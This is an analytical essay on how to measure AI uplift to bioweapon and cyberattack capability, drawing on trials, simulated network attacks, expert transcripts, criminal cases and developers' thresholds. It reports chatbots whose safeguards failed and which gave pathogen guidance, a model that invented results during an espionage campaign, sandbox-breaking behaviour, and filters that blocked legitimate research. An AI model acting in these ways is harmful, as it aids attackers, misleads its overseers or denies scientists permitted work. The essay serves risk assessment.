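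Trials of beginners probably understate uplift, because an offender could practise with AI for a year, while Active Site, for example, gave its participants a four-hour course. The bias may be modest, since Hong and colleagues found no clear link in that trial between heavier use of AI and success. Anthropic's paired exercises may overstate uplift, because a lone offender may not have an AI specialist to help. Anthropic says that getting the best scientific work from its models still takes substantial expertise in both science and AI, and that performance falls quickly when the user steers the model badly.

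Researchers could reduce some of these differences by paying a large bonus for success, allowing more time or recruiting people who already use AI heavily. But they can't recruit real offenders. Nobody appears to have measured how large the biases are, so any correction is partly guesswork.

### When the AI does the work itself

In the April virology trial, Anthropic had Mythos Preview write five protocols without a human partner. They averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the 4.3 in protocols by biologists who used the model. In Zhang and colleagues' trial, too, models had often outscored the novices using them. If a model works as well alone as with an expert, the user's skill matters less, because Tess and Felix can both give it the task and wait. Someone still has to do the physical work in biology, but an AI system may be able to carry out every step of a computer attack.

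The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes such a test from April 2026. The institute built a simulated company network and divided an attack on it into 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. It estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven that failed. Performance was still improving when the model reached its computing limit, so a higher limit might have raised the success rate.

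A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, according to an institute post quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would do at least this much better by luck about 18% of the time. The newer version also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which strengthens the case that it had improved, because the earlier version had failed to finish that simulation.

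A small gain in reliability at each step can make a model much more likely to finish a long attack. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model that completed the whole attack 30% of the time would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time. Raising the success rate at each step to 98.4% would double the completion rate to 60%.

Real targets differ from the simulation in several ways. The AI Security Institute gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. The network had no active defenders and lacked common defensive tools, and the institute did not penalize the model for actions that would have set off alarms. The institute concludes that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone has gained access, but that the test can't show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

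Alarms matter especially for an attacker who wants to try again. An attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If defenders had a 50% chance of permanently shutting the attacker out after each failure, the chance of ever succeeding would be only 46%, even with no limit on the number of attempts the attacker was willing to make.

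The test also doesn't measure uplift to a person, because it doesn't compare human attackers with and without the model. An expert who could complete the attack in 20 hours would mainly save time, though that might allow attacks on many more networks. A novice might go from almost no chance to something near the model's own success rate, but would first have to get into a network and run a model that wouldn't refuse to attack it, and would then need to know what to do with the network afterwards. Someone with intermediate skills might do better than the model alone by helping where it gets stuck. To measure these differences, researchers would have to give the same network to people at each skill level, some with the model and some without.

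Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that sceptics point to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests but did not lead to a catastrophe when it was released. That may be because real targets are much harder than simulated ones, because safeguards worked, or because few people tried. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that a real company's defences do not always stop such systems.

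## Evidence without a control group: expert testers, criminals and attackers

Nobody can recruit real offenders for a trial, so much of the public argument about uplift relies on expert testers' transcripts and on criminal cases. These can show what a model told someone or what a criminal asked it to do, but they provide no comparison with a similar person who worked without the model.

### What the expert transcripts show

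The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) drew on more than a dozen chatbot conversations that scientists had shared with the newspaper. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test its product, said the chatbot described how to make a pathogen more dangerous and how to release it, answering "questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". Another scientist asked a Google research tool how to make a virus and got 8,000 words of instructions. He found mistakes in them but thought they could still have significantly helped someone with bad intentions.

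The companies replied that the conversations did not contain enough detail to let someone cause harm. Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. Google said that its newest models would refuse the more serious requests, and that its own biologists had found only public, harmless information in some of the answers.

The transcripts are good evidence that safeguards sometimes failed and that models could produce plans that specialists found alarming. The Times showed them to seven outside experts, one of whom called some of the proposed strategies "remarkably creative and realistic". But an expert can't tell from a transcript whether Colin could carry out the plan. The people asking the questions were also experts, who knew what to ask, could recognise a useful answer, and chose which conversations to share. Relman's remark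 weakens this objection, because users need less skill when the model raises points they have missed.

The companies claimed both that the information is easy to find elsewhere and that the answers are too vague or inaccurate to use. Either claim would be a good reply if true, but the companies offered no comparison to support them. Anthropic has itself argued that an assistant can provide help that a website can't, so it isn't enough to show that each fact is public. Sanderford's distinction is sound, but we can't tell from it whether these answers would have been enough.

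A small experiment could test the first claim. A biologist could spend an hour researching each of the experts' questions with an ordinary search engine, and reviewers could grade the biologist's answers alongside the chatbot's without knowing which were which. The experiment would have to be private, and it would not show whether a novice could act on either set of answers.

Kevin Esvelt's demonstration has similar limits. In 2023 Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, asked ChatGPT how to assemble a dangerous pathogen, put the unassembled pieces in test tubes and had a colleague take them to a meeting at the White House. This showed that a specialist could get accurate instructions and obtain the parts, but not that a novice could assemble them. Esvelt could presumably also have listed the parts without ChatGPT.

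Some of the experts worried more about trained people than about novices. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons specialist, told The New York Times that experienced people often find it harder to turn a virus into a weapon than to make one, and that advice on logistics could help them refine a plan. If so, the transcripts would be most worrying if they reached someone like Felix, who has the laboratory skills but lacks an approach.

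### RAND's argument about models from 2024

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) made the stronger claim that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated person in developing biological weapons. They wrote the paper for RAND, which had earlier published the twelve-team planning trial.

Brent and McKelvey began by disputing that tacit knowledge keeps amateurs out. Their main example was Anders Breivik, a far-right terrorist with no scientific training who built a bomb in Norway in 2011. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a blog post about the paper, recounts how he learned from online sources, chose between methods and kept solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the lab work involved in handling animal viruses. They then identified "elements of success" in such projects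 that a model can put into words, such as how to carry out a procedure. Finally, they questioned three models (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about producing a particular virus, and judged the guidance accurate.

Breivik's case is hard to use in an argument about AI because he had no chatbot. It shows that a persistent amateur can learn difficult practical work from the internet. But if many people could do the same, the baseline without AI is higher and AI has less to add. He is also only one man, and we know about him because he succeeded, while people who fail and give up rarely leave a written account.

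The dialogues show, at most, that a model can put the necessary guidance into words. No novice followed it, and nobody attempted the same task with other sources. The Active Site trial came closer to testing the claim. Its AI group was no more likely than its control group to complete all three core tasks, partly because the models often gave novices wrong answers. So accurate answers in an expert's dialogue may not help a novice succeed, although Active Site's volunteers had only eight weeks and were far less determined than Breivik.

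Brent and McKelvey also complain that existing tests overlook the help AI can give to skilled people. Their own dialogues don't measure that help either, but the criticism is fair, since most large trials have recruited novices.

*Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* argues that what matters most is what a person can do at the lab bench. AI might lower the barrier to that hands-on work, or it might only make the parts that people can write down look "deceptively easy".

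*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review co-written by Sara Hooker of the AI company Cohere, had reached the opposite conclusion a year earlier, that current models posed no immediate risk. But it also found the existing studies early, often speculative and limited in their methods, and weak studies are a poor basis for reassurance as well as for alarm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a US national security commission saw no meaningful increase in risk over existing sources as of late 2024. The studies it cites in support include RAND's earlier research on attack planning, which was too imprecise to rule out a substantial effect.

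Some of the evidence that might settle the dispute is secret. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key findings about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face remain confidential to prevent misuse.

### Faster criminals and newly capable ones

Cybercrime provides more cases, mostly reported by AI developers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes criminals and spies whom the company found using Claude. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes the Chinese state sponsored.

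| Case | What the AI did | What Anthropic reported about the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Extortion of at least 17 organisations in a month | Broke into networks, sorted stolen data and wrote ransom notes | Doing the same by hand would have been harder and slower |
| Ransomware seller in the UK | Wrote and repaired the malicious software | Seemed unable to build the complex parts without AI |
| North Koreans in remote jobs under false identities | Wrote code and messages, and prepared them for interviews | Seemed unable to do basic technical work without AI |
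| Nine-month campaign against Vietnamese organisations | Gave advice and wrote code at nearly every stage | Showed expertise in several technical fields |
| GTG-1002's campaign against about 30 organisations | Did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work | People chose the targets and approved the main steps |

According to Anthropic, AI made the extortion easier, while it made the ransomware business and the remote jobs possible. But working faster can also let a criminal reach victims who would otherwise have escaped. If the extortionist could have attacked only four organisations that month by hand, then 13 of the 17 became victims because of AI.

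A tool can also enable an offender without increasing the number of crimes. Criminals sold ready-made ransomware long before chatbots existed, so the British seller's customers might have bought from someone else.

Anthropic infers what these people could not do from their conversations with Claude, in which they asked for help with elementary tasks. Someone who repeatedly fails to fix a simple error probably lacks the skill, but people also ask chatbots to do things they could do themselves. Readers can't judge which was true here, because the sample conversations in the report are simulations.

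The remote workers are the stronger of the two cases. North Korea used to train them for years at specialised institutions, and Anthropic argues that this limited how many it could send abroad. The scheme can grow if untrained people can now hold the same jobs. But if they only replace trained workers, AI has made the work possible for those individuals without adding much to the scheme.

A state-sponsored group like GTG-1002 could presumably have hired people to do what Claude did. The campaign broke into only a few of its targets, mostly with publicly available tools. Anthropic said the model sometimes exaggerated or invented results, so people had to check them. AI's large share of the work shows how much labour it replaced, but not how many of the break-ins would have failed without it.

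OpenAI's threat reports have mostly described attackers using AI to work faster. In February 2024 the company reported on five government-linked hacking groups and judged that GPT-4 gave them only limited help beyond what tools without AI could offer. In October 2025 it still saw attackers adding AI to old methods for speed, without gaining new offensive abilities.

OpenAI and Anthropic could both be right, because an ability can be new to a person without being new to the world. A man who can't program but now sells ordinary ransomware has gained a great deal, even though the ransomware isn't new. Similarly, in biology, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) notes that there had been no credible claims of AI suggesting an unknown route to a biological weapon, and describes AI's main role as making steps on known routes easier or more accessible.

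A year later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defined uplift as how much more harm someone causes with AI than without it, and judged it by speed, scale and depth. None of its cyber cases depended on an entirely new technique, but single operators were now attacking dozens of victims at once. One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. According to Anthropic, campaigns like this would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Most people may well have needed such a team, but the report does not establish what this activist could have done without AI.

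In the report's weapons cases, AI helped people who already had relevant expertise and equipment. A group in northern Yemen used Claude in place of software engineers while developing guided weapons. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. It had also built simulation tools that worked without Claude, so banning the group from Claude may not have stopped the programme.

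The five biology cases involved working scientists. Volz reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic could not determine whether their research was legitimate. One scientist was planning experiments on a dangerous animal virus. Anthropic judged that it had given this scientist mainly clerical help, partly because its safeguards had limited the scientist to its weakest models.

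Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that Claude is uplifting imminent biological threats. Many outside experts are more worried. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) cites a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey doesn't show how many of them had evidence that the public lacks.

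### Two explosions in 2025

On 1 January 2025, a US special forces soldier blew up a rented truck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which injured seven other people. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on buying supplies while planning the attack. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal acts.

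The soldier had a long military career and probably some training with explosives, so there is little reason to think he needed a chatbot. Federal investigators found the device cruder than they would expect from someone with his experience. ChatGPT may have saved him some searching, but the police have not publicly identified any step he could not have completed without it.

That May, a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. Federal prosecutors said he had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They also accused another man of sending him a large quantity of material for the bomb and staying with him for about two weeks while they experimented in a garage. The chat records prosecutors cited came from three days before the visit. Without the chatbot, the bomber would still have had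 the accomplice, the material and the internet. The accomplice died in custody in June, so no trial examined how much each source of help contributed.

Investigators could report the chatbot use in both cases because phones and computers keep records of it. Military training and conversations in a garage leave fewer records, so AI's role in an attack may look larger than it was.

In a third case, police in Gujarat, India, arrested a physician before any attack took place, on suspicion of trying to extract a toxin for the Islamic State group. An investigator told The New York Times that the physician had sought advice from ChatGPT and from Google searches with AI answers. OpenAI said that, judging by public reports, the information he wanted was already online. Nobody knows whether the attempt would have worked, with or without that advice.

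### Inferring what would have happened otherwise

To apply the "but for" test to a past case, an investigator can start with the offender's record. If someone failed for a year, started using a chatbot and finished two weeks later, the chatbot probably mattered. But that person may have learned enough from the failures to succeed soon without it. Failed attempts also often leave few traces, so an investigator may mistake a lack of records for a lack of skill. Offenders' own accounts can be unreliable too, because they have reasons to mislead. A defendant may blame the chatbot to get a lighter sentence, and a ransomware seller is unlikely to tell customers that he can't program.

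When an offender has used AI, similar crimes committed without it show that someone could do the same unaided, but not that this offender could have. In 1984 a religious group in Oregon, which had its own laboratory, made more than 700 people ill by contaminating food in restaurants. The attack shows that AI isn't necessary for such a crime, but it is weak evidence about what one person could do alone.

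Knowing how many people try and fail would help. Suppose 2,000 people attempt a crime without AI and 20 succeed, while 1,000 attempt it with AI and 30 succeed. The success rates are 1% and 3%. If the two groups are otherwise alike, at least two-thirds of the successes with AI depended on it. An investigator who knows only about the 50 successes can't calculate this, and might conclude from the 20 crimes committed without AI that AI makes little difference.

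With an individual offender's chat log, an investigator can ask whether the project needed each step that the AI carried out, whether the offender could have done it alone, and where else the offender could have found help. One short correction that rescues a project may matter more than hours of routine coding. But a log from one company doesn't show what the offender already knew or learned from another service. In a dating scam that Anthropic uncovered, for example, the operators used models from several providers for different jobs. A developer that sees only its own part of such an operation may overestimate or underestimate AI's total contribution.

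Using crime rates as evidence avoids the need to judge individual offenders. If AI enables many people to commit crimes, the number of crimes should rise, and a larger share of offenders should lack training. But the rarest crimes are too few to show such a change reliably. RAND counted 36 biological attacks in about 50 years, or about 3.6 every five years. If AI doubled that rate, a five-year count would have only about a 43% chance of showing a statistically significant increase at the 5% level, even on a one-sided test that treats the old rate as known exactly.

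Cybercrime is common enough to count, but many victims never report it, and the total can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Comparing crimes that require programming with similar ones that don't would remove some of this error, since a general change in crime or reporting should affect both. Defenders use AI too. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. The crime rate could therefore stay stable even if AI enabled many offenders, because it might also help stop others.

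The cases that developers publish are not a representative sample either. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel ones. Suppose 1,000 criminals use a chatbot, and 100 of them could not have committed their crimes without it. If the developer publishes one in ten of those 100 cases and one in a hundred of the other 900, readers will see ten criminals who needed the chatbot and nine whom it only helped. The share who needed it will look like more than half, when it is actually 10%. The published cases also leave out criminals whom nobody detected and people who got poor advice and gave up.

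Developers have mixed interests when they describe such cases. Wanting to look vigilant or to present their models as powerful may lead them to dramatise, while wanting to avoid blame may lead them to say that the information was already public. Security researchers criticised the GTG-1002 report for giving outsiders too little technical detail to check. Anthropic's 2026 report includes more traces that other companies can look for in their own systems. These can help confirm that an attack took place, but they don't show how skilled the attacker was.

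Bans are closer to an experiment. In October 2024, Anthropic blocked two of four accounts that a North Korean hacking group had just created, and the group abandoned the other two without sending a prompt. It continued its campaign anyway, developing new malicious software and, according to outside researchers, compromising more than 140 victims. Anthropic says the ban may have kept Claude from improving the campaign, which is possible, but the campaign evidently succeeded without Claude.

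The group may have switched to another company's model, so its success doesn't show what it could have done without any AI. Developers could learn more by tracking many groups after bans and comparing those they caught early with similar ones they caught late. The comparison would measure what one company's model adds to everything else the criminals can use, including its competitors' models.

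## How much uplift is enough to act on

A developer has to decide whether to release a model with a few trials to go on and no reliable count of the people who would misuse it. The measured uplift can't settle the decision alone, because it is only one part of the expected harm from a kind of project in a year:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

If a tool triples the chance of success and changes nothing else, it triples the expected harm. The table applies a threefold uplift to three projects, using invented numbers.

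| Project | Attempts a year | Chance of success without and with the tool | Deaths per success | Expected deaths a year without and with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack, rarely tried | 5 | 0.2%, 0.6% | 3 | 0.03, 0.09 |
| Small attack, often tried | 1,000 | 1%, 3% | 3 | 30, 90 |
| Catastrophic attack, almost never tried | 2 | 0.001%, 0.003% | 5 million | 100, 300 |

The tool adds 0.06 expected deaths a year in the first row, 60 in the second and 200 in the third. The third figure is an average over a very long time, because even with the tool the catastrophic attack would succeed about once in 17,000 years. Anyone who minds one enormous disaster more than many small ones would consider this risk worse than the average suggests.

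The same arithmetic gives the largest acceptable uplift. If H₀ is the expected harm without the tool and people will tolerate an increase of ΔH, the highest acceptable ratio is:

U = 1 + ΔH / H₀

If the tolerance is 50 extra deaths a year, the largest acceptable uplift is about 1,700 times for the rare small attack, 2.7 times for the common one and 1.5 times for the catastrophic one. A fixed threshold such as "five times" therefore makes sense only for a particular kind of project whose risk someone has already estimated.

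Trials can estimate at most the chance that an attempt succeeds, and usually for only part of a project. Estimates of the number of attempts and the harm from each success come from history and judgement. An AI tool can change both of these, for instance by drawing in people who had been put off by the effort.

### From a trial result to a yearly risk

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, works through the calculation for one scenario, in which an individual or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six inputs:

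- how many people there are with each level of training
- what share of them could make the virus in a laboratory
- what share would be caught or stopped
- what share would try in a given year
- how likely an attack is to grow into an epidemic
- how many people the epidemic would kill

Righetti then supposes that a randomized trial finds that AI systems enable an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus of a certain complexity, and that an expert panel like RAND's finds that they help produce satisfactory attack plans. He estimates that, without further safeguards, the yearly chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1.0%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. He values the added harm at roughly $100 billion.

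In Righetti's model, the number of people able to make the virus grows elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the yearly risk grows only sevenfold because most of the newcomers have no doctorate in laboratory biology. He assumes that about 0.3 in a million people with such a doctorate try each year, compared with 0.03 in a million people with a bachelor's degree. He also assumes that AI doubles the rate for people with a bachelor's degree, so part of the added risk comes from people being more likely to try.

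A trial could measure the rise in the share of people able to make the virus, and a panel could score the plans. The other inputs rest on case studies, comparisons with other kinds of events, interviews and forecasts, so the result is very uncertain. Righetti's 90% interval for the yearly risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 13%, and a perfect trial would probably leave most of that range. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6% a year. Their rough agreement with him is mildly reassuring, but they had his report when they made their estimates.

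Expert judgement can also be badly wrong on questions whose answers can be checked. Most participants in the survey behind *AI-enabled biorisk memo* thought that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025.

We can also apply Righetti's 10-point test to the Active Site trial. The share of people who completed all three core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower with AI, with a standard 95% interval from about 10 points lower to 7 points higher. So although the trial could not exclude a risk ratio above 2, it is fairly good evidence that mid-2025 models did not raise completion by 10 points in eight weeks. For the virus task alone, the gain was 6 points and the interval extends to about 18, so anyone who thinks that task is closer to Righetti's test can't exclude a 10-point rise.

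### The 2025 decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic quantified its own threshold when it tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025. It recruited participants through two contracting companies and gave them up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had one of the Claude models with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the main steps.

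Plans scored an average of 25% in the control group, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4, which Anthropic reported as uplifts of 1.70 and 2.53. The company had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 5 or more would create significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. Both models were below 2.8, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 was too close to that threshold to rule out the danger, and released it with stronger safeguards.

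The trial could clear a model or leave it in the uncertain middle, but it could not show that a model had passed the upper threshold, because the control group scored too high. The control group averaged 25%, so the ratio would have been only 4 even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan. Anthropic also allowed a "raw uplift" of 0.8 to count, but if that means the difference between the average scores, the maximum possible was 0.75.

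The 2.53 figure was also imprecise. Anthropic gave the averages as 25% ± 13% and 63% ± 13% but did not define the margins. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. If they are standard errors, which describe the uncertainty in the averages, the interval is far wider and its upper end is above 5. Both intervals include 2.8, so Anthropic was right that the trial had not ruled out a worrying uplift. For Sonnet 4, the interval is about 1.1 to 2.5 if the margins are standard deviations, which is entirely below 2.8.

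These ratios compare scores, and every plan had at least one critical failure. The trial therefore provides no evidence that Opus 4 enabled anyone to write a workable plan. Anthropic acknowledged that written trials are weak stand-ins for real projects, and said it had kept a similar threshold to be cautious.

Other tests gave mixed results. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as reassuring and one above 80% as a sign of danger. Opus 4's best results were 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Expert testers reported substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But on 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, slightly fewer than the previous model and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

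According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had already decided, after releasing its previous model, to use stronger protections on its next, most advanced one, whether or not it had established a need for them. It wanted to have them working before they became necessary, and to learn from using them. The protections included classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help, and better security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic said it was still working out whether Opus 4 needed all these protections and might return to the weaker standard if it did not.

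The trial contributed to the decision but did not determine it. Anthropic might have relaxed the safeguards later if the result had been 1.2, but would have kept them in place at 2.53 or even 4.

### Known weapons and novel weapons

Anthropic has since split its chemical and biological threshold in two. In its public summaries, Anthropic (2026) describes the lower one, CB-1, as the ability to "significantly help someone with a basic technical background" make known chemical or biological weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. The company treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

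Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as CB-1, meaning that it applies the CB-1 safeguards without claiming to have shown that the model would enable a novice to make a weapon. It handles its smaller models the same way. It ran only automated tests on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, because the model was not at the frontier, and treated it as CB-1 too.

Time saved can count towards the CB-1 threshold. *RSP Evaluations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy and its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, says the model has probably crossed that threshold, partly because its specific advice could save time even for experts like Ingrid, for whom that would be a convenience.

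Anthropic's CB-2 threshold has become harder to reach, at least as written. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, reports that the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Since version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, a model has had to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that made a competent team twice as fast could plausibly meet the old description and would meet the new one only if the team could also do without its specialists.

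*Claude Fable 5*, the system card that Anthropic published in June 2026 for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, states that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, the higher threshold, for which significant uplift was no longer enough. It called this conclusion "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

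A model that falls below the CB-2 threshold can still get extra restrictions. Opus 5.5 has broader safeguards than Opus 5, and Anthropic says these also limit biology research that could do good as well as harm. This seems more sensible than relying on a single threshold, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold the company accountable, because no published threshold determines when the broader safeguards begin.

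### Significant help or enabling help

Other developers' rules also differ on whether a model must make the harm possible or only contribute to it. The table gives the most recent wording found for each company, with the main test at each level.

| Developer and level | What the model must do | What that requires | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with basic training make known weapons | Significant help | Replaced a similar 2025 threshold |
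| Anthropic, CB-2 | Take the place of world-leading specialists in developing novel weapons | Close to enabling | Reworded in 2026 |
| OpenAI, High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables people with basic training to create known threats | Enabling | Rewrite announced in August 2026 |
| Google, cyberattacks | Assist with "high impact cyber attacks" | Help | None identified |
| Meta, Critical | Substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario | Significant help, with enabling as one of two routes | Earlier version required unique enabling |

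Vaccaro and colleagues quote the OpenAI and Google phrases. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum summarized the test at Google and other developers as whether a model "significantly enables" people with limited expertise, which combines the two ideas. A tool either enables a particular person to finish or it doesn't, so "significantly" presumably refers to how many people it enables or how much it raises their chances of success.

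Under OpenAI's wording, a chatbot would count if it got only people like Colin to the end of a project, but not if it only saved people like Marta a month. Under Anthropic's CB-1, both might count. Summaries easily lose this distinction. For example, *AI and biological risk forecasting key capability thresholds* describes the lower thresholds at OpenAI and Anthropic together as substantial assistance to novices.

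The wording of a company's rule may matter less than its tests. No developer can watch a novice finish a weapon, so even a company whose rule applies only when a model enables someone to build one has to infer this from plans, questions and laboratory tasks. Very few companies have said how large a measured gain would make them act. Anthropic has published figures of 2.8 and 5, and Amazon has published a threshold of a tenth of a measure's range.

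Meta has made its test easier to meet, while Anthropic has made its test for novel weapons harder to meet. Neither change is necessarily wrong, but what it means for a model to be "below the threshold" depends on which version of the threshold was in force when the claim was made.

### When uplift cannot be ruled out

In 2025, Anthropic acted because it could not show that the uplift was small, which put the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Vaccaro and colleagues defend the same priority, arguing that a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm. How much more harm it does depends on quantities that anyone making this argument should state.

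Suppose there is a probability q that a model provides serious uplift, which would add harm worth H a year. A safeguard would prevent a share s of that harm and would itself cost C a year in blocked research and other inconvenience. The safeguard is worth having if:

q × s × H > C

If H is $100 billion, as Righetti estimates, and the safeguard would prevent half the harm at a cost of $1 billion, it is worth having when q is above 2%. If H is actually $10 billion, q has to be above 20%. People who agree completely about a trial can therefore disagree about the release because they differ on H or C.

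The burden of proof also determines whether a small trial helps or hurts a developer. With 20 people in each group, a rule that requires a statistically significant gain before anyone acts would catch a dangerous model that raises the success rate from 10% to 25% at most one time in four. A rule that restricts a model unless the trial excludes a gain of 10 percentage points would restrict a harmless model, which leaves the rate at 10%, more than 80% of the time. With 200 people in each group, the first rule would catch the dangerous model about 98% of the time, and the second would restrict the harmless one only about one time in ten.

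A company that wants to sell its model freely benefits from running small trials under the first rule, but has to run large ones under the second. This is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer, even for someone who thinks the danger is modest.

The opposing argument is that no trial can exclude every amount of uplift, so a rule based on "cannot be ruled out" needs a margin like the one in an equivalence test. Easy tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic distinguishes rule-out tests, which a model must fail to be considered safe, from rule-in tests, which are harder and usually involve human trials. By 2025 a standard virology test could no longer rule anything out, because even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under its weaker standard, scored above human experts. Once models pass every rule-out test, a developer without good human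 trials can never rule out uplift, even if the models enable no one. Ho and Berg (2025) published *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* within weeks of the Opus 4 decision.

Restrictions can block harmless requests. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% in August 2026, mainly to reduce false alarms, but kept blocking work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the company had come to see most of the earlier blocks as unnecessary. The successor, Fable 5.2, still blocks most biology research tasks, though about 40% fewer than the version before it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

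Scientists also dispute which work is dangerous. Kristian Andersen, a virologist at Scripps Research, told the journal *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments in Anthropic's five published biology cases were basic biology, according to the Greek news article *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* from Dnews. Studying how a mutation changes a virus can help researchers understand or treat a disease, and a filter that can't detect a user's purpose will block some of that research.

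But the harm a restriction does to legitimate research also depends on what alternatives remain. When Fable 5.2 blocks a biology request, an older model, Opus 5, answers instead, so the scientist loses only what Fable 5.2 would have added. Organisations can also apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the version with fewer restrictions, through a verification programme for life scientists. The restrictions probably most affect people without an institution to vouch for them, such as students and independent researchers.

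The benefit is also uncertain, since a safeguard prevents nothing when it is switched off. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). Contractors are less worrying than the general public, but the share of harm prevented, s, is evidently smaller than a description of the classifiers would suggest.

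The case for acting before doubts are resolved is strong when the possible harm is very large and the restriction is narrow and easy to reverse, as Anthropic intended its restrictions to be in 2025. The case weakens as a restriction covers more of a research field, so a safeguard that blocks most of biology needs better evidence than one that blocks a few kinds of request.

Developers still largely make these judgements themselves. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* points out that developers often set the scope of outside testing and have no obligation to act on what auditors find. It proposes that the US government require independent biological tests of any model it buys or deploys, and that developers who submit to testing and fix the problems receive some protection from lawsuits.

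### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can check such a judgement only if they know how the developer reached it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, which they wrote after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, AI companies and other organisations. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

- **Threat:** what capability the test measures, who might misuse it and how, which results would show that the capability is present or absent, and an example question.
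- **Test and grading:** how many questions there were, who wrote the marking scheme, who graded the answers and how often graders agreed.
- **Getting the model's best performance:** which version the developer tested, which safeguards were on, and what it did to bring out the model's full ability.
- **Model results:** averages, uncertainty and the number of runs.
- **Human comparison:** who the people were, how the developer recruited them and how their test differed from the model's, or why there was no such comparison.
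- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, what evidence would have changed its mind, how long staff had to study the results before release, and whether they disagreed.

A report scores a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. Developers can withhold dangerous details without losing credit if they give those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body.

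The request for score ranges is the most relevant to thresholds. McCaslin and colleagues give an invented model report in which the threshold is 60%, the score of human novices. A model that scored below 60% would almost certainly lack the capability, but a higher score would be only minor evidence that the model had it. The fictional developer registered this interpretation before the test.

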